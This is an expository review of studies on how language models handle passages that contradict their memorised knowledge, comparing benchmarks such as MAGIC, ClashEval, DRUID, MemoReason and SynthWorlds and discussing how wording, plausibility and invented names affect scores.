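Feng and colleagues looked for the first required fact missing from each line of reasoning. Depending on the subject, 7.9–14.6% of all facts were the first to be missed, and another 7.6–32.2% were missed after an earlier mistake. One missed update can therefore cause errors in several later steps, much as rejecting the first altered fact in a ConFiQA chain makes the rest irrelevant.

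Some of the first failures involved facts that the model had known in the probing stage, so conflict can't explain all of them. Using every fact also didn't guarantee success. When o4-mini received the missing facts on the programming tasks, its reasoning supported all the required facts 77.0% of the time, but only 40.6% of its replies also contained a working program.

#### What true facts change

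True updates avoid the debate over whether a good model should reject a false passage, because the updated answer is correct. They are also consistent with other facts, whereas moving Kyiv to South America contradicts much of what the model learned about Ukraine. But a model whose training ended before an election can't distinguish a real new president from an invented one, so rejecting the update may still be reasonable.

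TRACK can't replace an altered-passage test. The model may have an outdated answer for an "unknown" fact, or it may never have learned the fact at all, and only an outdated answer creates a conflict. The scores also don't separate outdated answers from other mistakes, so they can't be used to calculate a memorisation ratio. As newer models learn the updates in training, the same questions will produce fewer conflicts.

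### Whether more conflicts are easier to notice

Two of the patterns at the start of this section depend on a model detecting something wrong with the passage. The model might then reject the passage or treat it as fiction. A second altered fact gives it another chance to detect a problem, so more conflicts could change how it handles the whole text.

*MAGIC* (Lee, Lee and Kim, 2025) tests a related ability by giving models two texts and asking them to find any contradictions, using only those texts. Its 1,080 pairs contain one to four conflicts each. In one pair, the first text says that Moscow contains the Staroye Kryukovo district, while the second says that Moscow borders Odintsovo and that Odintsovo contains the district. This is a multi-hop conflict because a reader has to combine two statements to find it. In a single-hop conflict, the texts contradict each other directly.

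Some relations and entities came from Wikidata, and OpenAI's o3-mini proposed the contradictions. Lee and colleagues removed trivial and incoherent ones by hand. They gave one score for recognising that a pair contained a conflict and another for locating every conflict in it. The table shows average results across five models: Mixtral 8x7B, Llama 3.1 70B, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o-mini and o1.

| Number of conflicts | Single-hop: recognised | Single-hop: all located | Multi-hop: recognised | Multi-hop: all located |
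|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.9% | 63.0% | 46.1% | 32.7% |
| 2 | 76.3% | 48.6% | 59.4% | 29.1% |
| 3 | 85.9% | 48.2% | 65.9% | 25.3% |
| 4 | 87.6% | 42.2% | 69.2% | 15.3% |

With more conflicts, models more often recognised that the texts disagreed but less often located every disagreement. The scoring rules make this likely even if a model handles each conflict equally well, because the first score requires noticing only one conflict and the second requires locating all of them. If a model could locate each single-hop conflict 63% of the time, independently of the others, it would locate all four 16% of the time. The actual figure was 42.2%, so a model that finds one conflict seems more likely to find the others. Multi-hop conflicts were harder on both measures, which is another reason to vary the number of hops and the number of conflicts separately.

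People did better in a small trial, in which three annotators each checked 20 pairs. They recognised 92.5% of the conflicts and located 83.3%. Some pairs were ambiguous, and Lee and colleagues note that o1 often found no conflict in such cases.

In an altered-passage test, the model sees only the altered passage and has to compare it with memory. *MAGIC* suggests that several altered facts should make the passage look more suspicious, but it doesn't indicate how a model will respond. The models in ConFiQA mostly didn't give the answer from memory more often when several facts were altered.

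### One altered fact in several documents

"Several conflicts" can also mean that several documents repeat the same altered fact. This happens in retrieval systems when some pages are up to date and others aren't. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) tested such a mixture with Fusion-in-Decoder, a model that reads up to 100 retrieved passages before it answers.

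The researchers began with questions that the model had answered correctly, from Natural Questions and the trivia collection TriviaQA. Of the 100 passages for each question, an average of 17 mentioned the answer for Natural Questions and 22 for TriviaQA. The researchers replaced the answer with another name of the same type in a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the passages that mentioned it.

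When Chen and colleagues changed the answer in every passage, the model gave the original answer to only 2.4% of the Natural Questions items and 4.9% of the TriviaQA items. When they changed it in a random half of the passages, the model gave the original answer more often than the new one, by 52% to 25% on Natural Questions and 59% to 15% on TriviaQA. They conclude that the model used its memory to choose between the passages.

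Memory is a reasonable explanation, but the original name also fitted the passage better than the new one, which was a random substitute. When the researchers used more realistic alternatives, such as answers from an outdated version of Wikipedia, the model favoured the original less.

It also mattered which documents they changed. Altering a random quarter of the passages that mentioned the answer changed the model's reply about 8% of the time. Altering the quarter that the search program ranked highest, or that the model gave most attention, changed it about 30% of the time. In another experiment on Natural Questions, they altered every passage that mentioned the answer except a few of those the model attended to most:

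| Passages left unaltered | Original answer | New answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.3% | 33.1% |
| 3 | 69.2% | 12.4% |
| 5 | 78.5% | 6.0% |

The model apparently relied on a few passages and largely ignored the rest, so the number of altered documents is of little use unless the evaluator also reports which ones were altered. The model's confidence did not reliably reflect the disagreement either. On Natural Questions, the probability it assigned to the original answer fell in only 48% of cases when a quarter of the passages were altered, and in 52% when all were.

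The number of passages used in training also mattered. The model trained and tested with one passage had a memorisation ratio of 14.1% on Natural Questions, compared with 3.6% for the model that used 100. A single retrieved passage contained the answer only about half the time, while a set of 100 contained it 89% of the time. The model trained on single passages was therefore more likely to learn to answer without them, as Longpre and colleagues found with T5.

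Mixed sources still cause trouble for models newer than Fusion-in-Decoder. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* (2026) gave Qwen3-8B evidence as both ordinary text and triples. The model's exact-match score was 76.3% with accurate evidence, 52.4% with conflicting text and 7.6% with conflicting triples. The form of the conflict made a much larger difference here than adding conflicts did in ConFiQA. An evaluator who compares one altered fact with several should therefore keep both the kind of source and the number of hops the same.

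## Easy wording versus hard wording

A passage can make the same altered fact easier or harder for a model to use. Evaluators sometimes grade their items this way, but "hard wording" can refer to at least four different properties:

- how many words the question shares with the passage
- whether the passage states the altered fact or only implies it
- how coherent and detailed the supporting text is
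- how plausible the new value is

The table gives an easy and a hard version of each, using the question "In which city was Marie Curie born?" The memory answer is Warsaw, and the altered passage changes her birthplace to Kraków, except in the last cell.

| Property | Easy version | Hard version |
|---|---|---|
| Shared words | The city in which Marie Curie was born is Kraków. | Marie Curie came into the world in Kraków. |
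| Stated or implied | Marie Curie was born in Kraków. | Marie Curie was born a short walk from Wawel Castle. |
| Coherence and detail | Marie Curie was born in Kraków. Her parents taught at schools there, and she stayed until she left for Paris. | Marie Curie was born in Kraków, the present capital of Poland. |
| Plausibility of the new value | Marie Curie was born in Kraków. | Marie Curie was born in Honolulu. |

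It is hard to change one property without changing another. The sentence about Wawel Castle works only if the model has already learned that the castle is in Kraków. Adding that fact to the passage would remove that dependence but add a reasoning hop.

### Shared words

Many tests of long texts hide one relevant sentence, the "needle", in a large amount of irrelevant text. Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025), in *NoLiMa*, point out that a model can often find the needle by looking for words from the question, so they wrote needles that share as few words as possible with their questions. In an example given in *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), the needle is that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

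*Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports NoLiMa scores for two small models. As the text grew from about 4,000 to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell from 36.7% to 17.2%, and Qwen3-4B's fell from 30.6% to 4.0%. On an ordinary question-answering task, both models scored above 85% at the shorter length and above 75% at the longer one. The paper's method, which adjusts how a model handles word positions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 4,000 tokens to 56.5%, so at least some of the errors probably occurred because the model didn't find the needle.

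These scores don't show that low overlap makes models rely on memory. Yuki is an invented character, so the models had no remembered answer to give. The Dresden question also combines low overlap with a need for inference, because the needle only implies the answer. And the texts are far longer than a typical altered passage, so the models had much more to search through.

*The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) describes a version closer to an altered-passage test. It adds a second needle that either agrees with world knowledge or contradicts it, and models must cite the needles that support their answers. Comparing results for agreeing and contradicting needles would show how much a conflict adds to the difficulty of finding the text, and the citations would show whether the model found it.

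### Stated or implied

Implied facts make questions harder even without a conflict. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)*, used the answers of 5,000 models to estimate the difficulty of 1,267 questions from Winogrande, a test in which models use common sense to fill a gap in a sentence. They placed models and questions on one scale:

chance of a right answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

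Sentences that depended on an unstated intermediate step were about 0.92 harder on this scale than the others. A model with a 50% chance of correctly answering a question of the easier kind would have about a 29% chance on one that was 0.92 harder. None of these questions contained an altered fact. Most of the causes of difficulty that Cui and colleagues identified involved the reasoning a question required, not surface features such as its length.

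We should therefore expect fewer answers that match the passage when it only implies the altered fact, whether or not a model favours its memory. The tests based on Lionel Messi's move to Inter Miami showed this drop, but the models also had to remember facts about the club.

### Coherence and detail

In *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) compared two ways of contradicting a model. They asked eight models questions without a passage and had each write a background paragraph supporting its answer. In one condition, they replaced the answer in that paragraph with a random name of the same type. In the other, ChatGPT wrote a new paragraph supporting a different answer.

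When an edited paragraph called London the capital of the USA but still mentioned the Washington Monument, ChatGPT answered "Washington D.C." The models often kept to their own answers after such edits, especially the three commercial ones, but they rarely did so when the passages were newly written. On PopQA, a set of questions built from Wikidata, the memorisation ratio was between 1.7% and 15.8% when the models received two newly written passages.

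Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to coherence, but the passages also differed in other ways. The edited paragraph about London still contained clues to the original answer. The new passages also included arguments for their claims. One described Néma as the capital of the Kingdom of France and cited the French government's official website as proof.

The two conditions probably also covered different facts. If a model's own answer was wrong, the new passage supported the true answer, so some of the models' apparent gullibility was switching from a wrong answer to the right one. This could affect many items, since ChatGPT answered 44.4% of the PopQA questions incorrectly and 44.6% correctly. The edited paragraphs replaced the true answer, so they seem to have covered only facts that the model had right.

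A smaller experiment in the same study gives better evidence that detail matters. ChatGPT received one passage supporting its own answer and one opposing it, and chose the opposing answer 56.7% of the time. When the researchers reduced the opposing passage to a bare statement of its answer, the rate fell to 18.8%. Reducing the supporting passage in the same way made almost no difference. A bare statement is easier to read than a paragraph, so reading difficulty can't explain the drop. ChatGPT seems to have needed more support for a claim that contradicted its memory than for one that agreed with it.

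#### Repeating a sentence

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) argue in *Investigating Context Faithfulness in Large Language Models* that long passages make it unclear whether a model rejected a claim or failed to understand it. They therefore began with a single plain sentence, such as one giving a false number of episodes for a television season. They then repeated the sentence, reworded it or added details. The models chose among the answer given in the passage, the answer from their own memory and "uncertain".

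The table shows results on Natural Questions for four models from 2023 and 2024. Each cell gives the percentages of passage, memory and uncertain answers, in that order. The last column covers slightly fewer questions.

| Model | One sentence | Same sentence three times | Three different wordings | Three sentences with added detail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 48.0 / 50.0 / 2.0 | 80.9 / 17.3 / 1.8 | 87.3 / 11.3 / 1.5 | 58.6 / 39.9 / 1.5 |
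| ChatGPT | 75.2 / 19.5 / 5.4 | 72.8 / 22.1 / 5.2 | 86.8 / 9.6 / 3.7 | 84.2 / 13.3 / 2.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 59.9 / 26.4 / 13.7 | 76.1 / 11.8 / 12.1 | 83.3 / 9.4 / 7.4 | 80.9 / 11.5 / 7.6 |
| Claude 3.5 | 56.4 / 2.0 / 41.6 | 88.2 / 0.3 / 11.5 | 93.1 / 0.3 / 6.7 | 71.3 / 3.7 / 25.0 |

GPT-4 gave the memory answer half the time after reading one plain sentence. It is unlikely to have misunderstood the sentence that often. Repeating the sentence added no information, yet GPT-4's memory answers fell by about two thirds. Repetition may have made the claim look deliberate or given the model more text to copy. Repetition had no effect on ChatGPT, which followed the passage more often only when the wording varied or the passage gave more detail.

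Li and colleagues also measured how firmly each model held each fact. They asked the question in seven different wordings, grouped matching answers and calculated:

memory strength = sum over groups of (share of answers × natural log of that share)

Seven matching answers give a score of 0, six matching answers and one different answer give −0.41, and seven different answers give −1.95. The strongest of the four categories ran from −0.25 to 0, so it contained only questions that the model answered the same way all seven times. In all six models tested, the share of memory answers rose with memory strength. This supports the intuitive view that strongly memorized facts are harder to override, at least when the passage states the new fact plainly.

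#### Text and triples in newer models

In the April 2026 benchmark ConflictQA, false triples misled Qwen3-8B far more than false text did. The benchmark mainly tests conflicts between two supplied sources, rather than between a passage and the model's memory. *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning* reports the same pattern for all 12 models tested on its 802 single-hop questions. GPT-5.1's exact-match score was 87.3% with accurate evidence, 51.9% with false text and 32.1% with false triples. Some of the lost points came from replies that gave both answers.

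The preference for triples weakened when models reasoned step by step. In one example, a triple correctly placed Richard Nixon's death in New York City, while a text of about 200 words placed it in Los Angeles. GPT-4o gave both cities when asked directly. When told to reason first, it chose Los Angeles because the text was more detailed.

On multi-hop questions, false text lowered DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 22 points in ordinary mode and 43 in reasoning mode. Detailed wording can still mislead fairly recent models, and reasoning doesn't necessarily protect them.

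### How plausible the new value is

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) altered documents for nearly 1,300 questions by different amounts. They multiplied drug doses, sports records and numbers in the news by factors from 0.1 to 10, and moved years by up to a century. For names and places, a language model wrote slight, significant and comical changes. "Bob Green" could become "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" or "Blob Lawnface".

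For example, without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of the drug olanzapine as 20 mg. The correct figure was 30 mg. The model accepted documents that gave 30 or 45 mg, but kept to 20 mg when the document gave 3, 12 or 300 mg.

All the models that Wu and colleagues analysed in this way followed the document less often as the new value moved further from the expected one. When a model's own answer had been correct and the document was wrong, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. These are 2024 models, but the newer ones that Luo and colleagues tested were also less likely to follow a document when it was implausible.

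An implausible number is no harder to read than a plausible one. If a model gives "45 mg" from one document but doesn't give "300 mg" from another with the same wording, it has evidently compared the value with information from outside the document. Models also followed the document less often when they were more confident in their own answers, as measured by the probability they assigned to them. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 points, depending on the subject.

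### When hard wording only makes reading harder

A model that fails to find or understand the altered fact may answer from memory because it has no other basis for an answer. The same failure goes unnoticed with the original passage, because the answer from memory is correct. Researchers who make the usual comparison between original and altered passages can therefore mistake a reading problem for a preference for memory.

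Suppose a model knows every original fact, follows every passage it understands, and otherwise answers from memory. It understands 95% of the passages with easy wording and 70% of those with hard wording.

| Invented results | Easy wording | Hard wording |
|---|---|---|
| Original passages | 100% | 100% |
| Altered passages | 95% | 70% |
| Fictitious passages | 95% | 70% |

The two drops differ by 30 − 5 = 25 points, and all the extra errors are memory answers. But this model answered from memory only when it had not understood the passage. The fictitious passages reveal this cause because the model can't use memory to fill gaps in its understanding of them. Passages about facts the model doesn't know can serve the same purpose.

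Figures from Wu and colleagues allow a similar check on the amount of surrounding text. They gave two models either one document or that document with four others on similar subjects. The accurate documents in the table concern questions the model had got wrong on its own, so it couldn't have answered them correctly from memory.

| Replies | GPT-4o, one document | GPT-4o, five documents | Claude Opus, one document | Claude Opus, five documents |
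|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate document: gave the document's answer | 90.3% | 86.8% | 90.1% | 77.8% |
| Altered document: gave the document's answer | 58.2% | 38.3% | 28.7% | 23.7% |
| Altered document: gave the memory answer | 35.5% | 53.5% | 60.8% | 61.8% |

The extra documents lowered GPT-4o's score by only 3.5 points when the key document was accurate but by about 20 points when it was altered. Reading difficulty explains little of the larger drop. The extra documents may have made GPT-4o rely less on the altered one, or some of them may have contained the original fact. Claude Opus lost more points when the key document was accurate than when it was altered, and it answered from memory about as often with the extra documents as without them, so ordinary reading difficulty could account for its results.

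*Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) found that longer texts lower scores even when the model has retrieved the right information. According to *Hidden in the Haystack* (2025), models have more trouble finding short pieces of relevant text than long ones. Adding detail to an altered fact may therefore make it easier to find as well as more convincing.

### When polished wording raises scores

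Polished wording can also raise scores by making a model more likely to accept a claim, as the invented government website may have done, or by supplying some of the reasoning the model would otherwise have to do.

Lee, Oh and Thorne (2023), in *Knowledge Corpus Error in Question Answering*, demonstrated the second effect with accurate passages. They had language models rewrite the passages after seeing the question, then compared scores on both versions. Average scores rose by 3.1 points on Natural Questions, 4.8 on HotpotQA and 8.0 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that need several steps. Scores fell by 7.0 points on QASC, a multiple-choice science test. Lee and colleagues explain that the wrong options sometimes led the rewriting model to add distracting information.

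In one HotpotQA item, the original text covered a military unit's banshee logo and the mythology of banshees in separate paragraphs. The rewritten passage joined the two facts, which was most of what the question required. If an evaluator compares an unedited Wikipedia paragraph with an altered passage written by a language model, the altered passage may be easier in this way, which could hide a real tendency to answer from memory. The same model should therefore write both passages, with the same length, the same amount of support and the same number of mentions of the answer. The model should not see the question, or it may work out part of the answer.

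### Whether the effects carry over to real documents

Most of these passages are artificial, so their effects may be larger or smaller than those of real search results. Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues (2024), in *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested this with DRUID, a collection of 5,490 claim-evidence pairs. The claims came from fact-checking websites and most of the evidence came from ordinary web searches. People judged whether each piece of evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient. About half of the automatically retrieved evidence was insufficient or took no clear position, whereas artificial passages almost always settle the question.

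The researchers compared DRUID with two artificial datasets. CounterFact consists of short template sentences. The other, which they call ConflictQA, is the data from Xie and colleagues and is unrelated to the 2026 benchmark of that name. Two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B, judged each claim with and without the evidence.

Hagström and colleagues measured how far the evidence moved the probabilities of the answers "true", "false" and "none". They expressed each change as a share of the largest change possible in that direction. A rise from 20% to 60%, for example, is half of the possible rise and counts as 0.5. Changes in the direction of the evidence count as positive and others as negative. They then averaged the three values to get a score between −1 and 1.

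Supporting evidence moved the models more in the artificial datasets than in DRUID. Refuting evidence in the artificial datasets often moved them the wrong way, which rarely happened with DRUID. This was strongest on the data from Xie and colleagues, who had found models highly receptive to contradiction. Their study used different models and a different task, so even the direction of an effect may depend on how the evaluator asks the question.

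No single property of the wording predicted the results well in DRUID. The number of words shared between claim and evidence correlated with the models' use of supporting evidence in the data from Xie and colleagues, but not in DRUID. Llama followed refuting evidence less when it was long. Both models followed refutations from fact-checking sites more readily, possibly because such articles are direct and assertive.

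DRUID gives good reason not to assume that an effect measured on artificial passages will be the same size elsewhere. It doesn't show that wording is unimportant, because several properties vary together in real documents and correlations can't separate them. The study also overstates how rare conflicts are in real documents, since Llama's own judgement contradicted 58.1% of the supporting evidence in DRUID, compared with 97.4% in CounterFact. Claims from fact-checking sites are probably more disputed than most, and both models are small by current standards.

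### Which pattern would point to surface matching

A model that relies on surface matching finds the sentence most like the question and copies a suitable value from it. Its answers should depend on shared words but not on whether the value makes sense. Each property therefore needs its own gradient, a series of versions from easy to hard in which nothing else changes.

| Property made harder | What surface matching predicts | What else could lower the score |
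|---|---|---|
| Fewer shared words, fact still stated | Fewer passage answers, on altered and fictitious passages alike | Unusual or awkward synonyms |
| Fact implied instead of stated | Fewer passage answers | The extra inference, or a missing remembered fact |
| Less coherent or detailed support | Little change, if the key sentence stays the same | Less trust in the passage, or leftover clues to the original |
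| Less plausible value | No change, if the type of answer stays the same | Comparison with memory |

Only a drop on the first gradient is good evidence of surface matching. A drop on the second is compatible with surface matching, but a model that reasons would also do worse on implied facts. A drop on the fourth counts against pure matching, because a model that only matched words would copy "Honolulu" as readily as "Kraków".

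The first gradient becomes more informative if the passage also contains a rival value, as the distractor chains in CRiT-QA do. For example, the passage could state that Marie Curie came into the world in Kraków and that "the city in which Marie Curie's husband was born is Paris". The second sentence shares more words with the question but concerns the wrong person. A model that matches words should answer "Paris" more often as the wording of the first sentence becomes less similar to the question, while a model that understands both sentences should keep answering "Kraków". The evaluator should count "Paris" separately from the remaining "other" answers.

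## What a lower score on altered passages shows

A model can score lower on altered passages than on the originals for at least three reasons, only one of which is that it had been repeating memorised answers.

| Cause | What happens | Typical wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | The model gives the answer it memorised instead of the one in the passage | The memory answer |
| Loss of familiar names | The model reasons from both passages, but less well when it doesn't recognise the people, places and dates | An "other" answer |
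| A harder task | The changed version needs more steps or reads badly, so any reader would make more mistakes | An "other" answer |

Counting memory answers doesn't always reveal recall. A model may answer a question about Apollo 11 from memory, then have nothing to recall when the passage describes an invented space mission. Its wrong answer about the invented mission will look like a reasoning failure, although the model never reasoned about the original passage.

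### Changed rules instead of changed facts

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, faced the same difficulty when they changed the rules of 11 familiar tasks. For example, they asked GPT-4 and three other models of the time to add in base 9 instead of base 10, and to judge chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. To check that the models had understood each new rule, they also asked a simpler question, such as which number follows another in base 9.

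The models did consistently worse under the changed rules, though usually better than chance. They added more accurately in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11. Models that did well under the usual rules also tended to do well under the new ones. Wu, Qiu and colleagues concluded that reasoning and reciting are "not a dichotomy", because the same model can do some of each.

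They also explained how the scores could mislead in either direction. One task was to name a particular note of a well-known melody in an unusual key. A musician might recall the note in the usual key and then transpose it, and a lower score could reflect that extra step.

A score can also overstate a model's reasoning if the model translates the altered task back into the familiar one. Suppose a model has memorised a logic puzzle about dogs, and the altered version is about headphones. The model could change "headphones" to "dogs", recall the conclusion and change "dogs" back to "headphones". It would answer correctly without working through the puzzle.

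Passages that change only names have this weakness too. Changing the numbers as well makes the trick less useful, because the model has to calculate a new answer.

### The same questions about invented subjects

*MemoReason*, from September 2026, is the most careful attempt to separate the three causes. Tighidet and colleagues used 100 documents, mostly Wikipedia introductions to famous subjects such as companies, space missions and natural disasters. Each document had 12 questions and ten fictitious versions.

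The questions are of four types: finding a stated fact, arithmetic, reasoning about time, and other inferences. Within each type, some questions have answers that change with the invented details, some have answers that stay the same, and some have no answer in the document.

Rules keep the fictitious versions coherent. If 14 casualties consist of nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and lifespans must be realistic. A language model drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them, correcting almost half of the question-answer pairs. The annotators also toned down phrases such as "the greatest sprinter", which would identify the real person despite the invented name.

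The table gives results for all nine models. The accuracy figures cover all 1,200 questions, but the last two columns cover only the reasoning questions whose answers change.

| Model | Original passages | Fictitious passages | Gap (points) | Error ratio | Drop on reasoning questions (points) | Shortcut rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.67% | 92.30% | 3.37 | 1.78 | 7.8 | 2.0% |
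| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.67% | 90.28% | 3.38 | 1.53 | 8.0 | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.75% | 88.80% | 2.95 | 1.36 | 6.6 | 1.2% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.75% | 87.65% | 3.10 | 1.34 | 7.0 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 89.08% | 86.34% | 2.74 | 1.25 | 6.5 | 2.3% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.25% | 85.91% | 1.34 | 1.11 | 6.5 | 1.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.25% | 76.88% | 1.37 | 1.06 | 6.6 | 3.2% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.92% | 75.61% | 5.31 | 1.28 | 8.1 | 1.0% |
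| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.25% | 66.42% | 2.83 | 1.09 | 7.8 | 2.5% |

All nine drops on reasoning questions are statistically significant. The overall gaps are smaller because they also include questions whose answers did not change and questions with no answer, where scores moved less and sometimes rose.

Tighidet and colleagues report four measures together because each can mislead alone:

- **Accuracy on fictitious passages** shows how well a model answers when it can't have memorised the details, but not whether it would have done better with familiar ones.
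- **The gap** shows the cost of the replacement, but a weak model can have a small gap simply because it does poorly on both versions. Llama-3.1-8B has one of the smallest gaps and ranks seventh in accuracy.
- **The error ratio** is the error rate on fictitious passages divided by the error rate on the originals. It reveals relative increases that a small gap can hide, as with Claude Sonnet 4.6.
- **The shortcut rate** measures how often a wrong answer to a fictitious passage repeats the real-world answer.

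A gap of a few points shows that a model does somewhat better with familiar material, not that it cannot reason. Claude Sonnet 4.6 correctly answered 89% of the 3,000 fictitious versions of reasoning questions with changed answers, getting 325 wrong. It can't have memorised these answers, because they depend on invented people and dates.

More reasoning didn't close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B had almost the same gap at high effort (4.36 points) as at medium effort, and was less accurate on both versions of the passages. The version of OLMo-3-7B trained to reason before answering beat the ordinary version on reasoning questions by 15.0 points on the familiar originals and 12.6 on the fictitious passages.

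### How much of the drop recall can explain

The shortcut rates, from 1.0% to 3.2%, suggest that the models rarely fell back on the real-world answer, but they aren't simply shares of all wrong answers. For a related experiment, Tighidet and colleagues calculated the share for each question and averaged over the questions, counting a question with no wrong answers as zero.

They seem to have used the same method for the main results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a shortcut rate of 1.0% on questions that ask for a stated fact, but it gave only 41 wrong answers to those questions, so a single repeated answer would be 2.4% of them. When a model is accurate enough to get every version of many questions right, the published rate can therefore be well below the plain share of its wrong answers that repeat the real-world answer.

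The main finding holds despite this problem. Under either method, real-world answers can't make up a larger share of all replies than the shortcut rate. Claude Sonnet 4.6 therefore gave the real-world answer to at most 2.0% of the fictitious reasoning questions, while its accuracy on them fell by 7.8 points. These answers can account for at most about a quarter of that drop. The limit is highest for Llama-3.1-8B, at just under half. The true shares are probably much smaller.

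The models may still have recalled answers only when they recognised the subject. To test this, Tighidet and colleagues changed only the numbers and dates, keeping the real names that could prompt recall. The four tested models had shortcut rates between 1.95% and 3.22%, 0.5 to 1 percentage point higher than when everything was replaced. Familiar names may prompt a little more recall, but it was still uncommon.

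The study doesn't report asking the original questions without the documents, which would show how many of the answers the models could have recalled.

### Familiar names or a harder task

Questions whose answers stay the same help separate recall from the other two causes, because a memorised answer to one of them would still be correct. Scores on reasoning questions of this kind fell by an average of 2.1 points across the nine models, compared with 7.2 points when the answer changed. Only three models had a statistically significant drop. Unfamiliar surroundings alone therefore seem to lower scores only slightly, and most of the loss appears when the answer itself is unfamiliar.

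An evaluator can't attribute the whole 7.2-point drop on altered passages to worse reasoning, because scores also fell by an average of 5.5 points on questions that only asked for a stated fact that had been changed. OLMo-3-7B-Think's score dropped more on these look-up questions than on reasoning questions (9.3 points compared with 8.1), while Claude Sonnet 4.6's dropped less (3.1 points compared with 7.8). The margins of error are several points wide, so the differences between models are uncertain.

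Invented names may simply be harder to handle than familiar ones. One fictitious document credits "Tarvien Molquesp" with forming the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council". A model probably has to split such a name into more pieces than a familiar one, and several such names may be hard to keep apart. People might find them harder too. Human accuracy on the two versions would help to show whether the rewriting made the task harder for everyone, but Tighidet and colleagues don't report it.

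They did separate the effects of names and numbers for three models, using only questions whose answers stay the same.

| Model | Original | New numbers and dates only | New names only | Everything new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 58.25% | 57.65% | 54.47% | 53.65% |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 74.50% | 73.75% | 73.17% | 71.70% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 86.50% | 82.05% | 84.77% | 82.55% |

New names significantly lowered OLMo-3-7B-Instruct's score, while new numbers and dates significantly lowered Qwen3.5-35B's. Neither change alone had a clear effect on OLMo-3-7B-Think. "Loss of familiar names" is therefore too narrow a description of the lower scores for some models, which may also benefit from familiar dates and quantities.

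If familiarity comes from seeing a name often in training, documents with the most common names should show the largest gaps. Tighidet and colleagues counted how often the replaced names appeared in OLMo-3-7B-Think's training text and found no clear relationship with the size of the gap (a correlation of −0.10, with a margin of error that includes zero). But all the documents are about well-known subjects, so the range of name frequencies may be too narrow to show a relationship.

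#### A study in which invented names helped

Gu, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *SynthWorlds*, found the opposite with a similar design. They generated 6,290 linked documents from Wikidata facts in two versions, one with real names and one with invented names. The sentences and the links between facts were the same in both. They also wrote 1,200 multi-hop questions that work in either version.

In one condition, a model received ten documents, including all those it needed. In another, it first had to search the collection. The scores below measure how many words a reply shares with the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 100.

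| Model | Documents supplied, real names | Documents supplied, invented names | One search, real names | One search, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 88.1 | 90.1 | 49.8 | 24.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.4 | 80.3 | 37.3 | 17.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 73.6 | 82.8 | 43.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 66.4 | 76.7 | 41.0 | 20.2 |

When given the right documents, all four models did better with invented names than with real ones. Gu and colleagues suggest that memory had interfered with the models' answers on the real-name versions, which would not happen when nothing is familiar.

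Scoring may also have contributed, because real people have more aliases, some of which the answer key might lack, while an invented person usually has only the name in the document. *MemoReason* avoids much of this problem by using a judge model.

Both studies tested the two GPT-OSS models, so differences between models can't explain the opposite results. The studies used different questions, texts, prompts and scoring. Removing familiar names evidently doesn't lower every kind of score.

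When the models had to search for documents, they did far better with real names than with invented ones, partly because the search worked better. With GPT-5-mini, it found 56.1% of the needed documents in the real-name collection and 45.0% in the invented-name collection. GPT-5-mini also scored 21.6 on the real-name questions without any documents, so it could have answered some of them from memory when the search failed. When a system retrieves its own passages, a lower score on altered passages may therefore come from worse search results, from the loss of remembered answers, or from both, even if the model reads invented names perfectly well.

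### When the questions change as well

Tighidet and colleagues criticise an earlier test, *CofCA*, for using different questions in its two conditions. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) used a language model to replace names and other key phrases in 300 Wikipedia passages, then translated the passages into Chinese and back to change the wording. They created 900 new multi-hop questions about the rewritten passages and, for comparison, drew 900 questions from three existing datasets.

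GPT-4's answers matched exactly on 69.9% of HotpotQA questions but only 53.1% of the new two-hop questions. Wu, Yang and colleagues attribute such gaps to memorisation of the existing datasets. Tighidet and colleagues object that the new questions may have been harder, which could explain the entire difference.

The scores on the existing datasets support the objection. GPT-4 scored 69.9% on HotpotQA, 59.7% on 2WikiMultihopQA and 57.3% on MuSiQue, so its score varied by 12.6 points among questions about real facts. It scored only 4.2 points lower on the new two-hop questions than on MuSiQue. The size of the "memorisation" gap therefore depends heavily on the dataset chosen for comparison.

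The objection has less force against a smaller experiment in the same study, which used 300 passages from HotpotQA and two-hop questions throughout.

| Model | Original HotpotQA | After replacement | After replacement and rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 78.35% | 71.55% | 68.18% |
| GPT-4 | 71.35% | 65.62% | 63.49% |
| GPT-3.5 | 64.58% | 60.74% | 57.94% |

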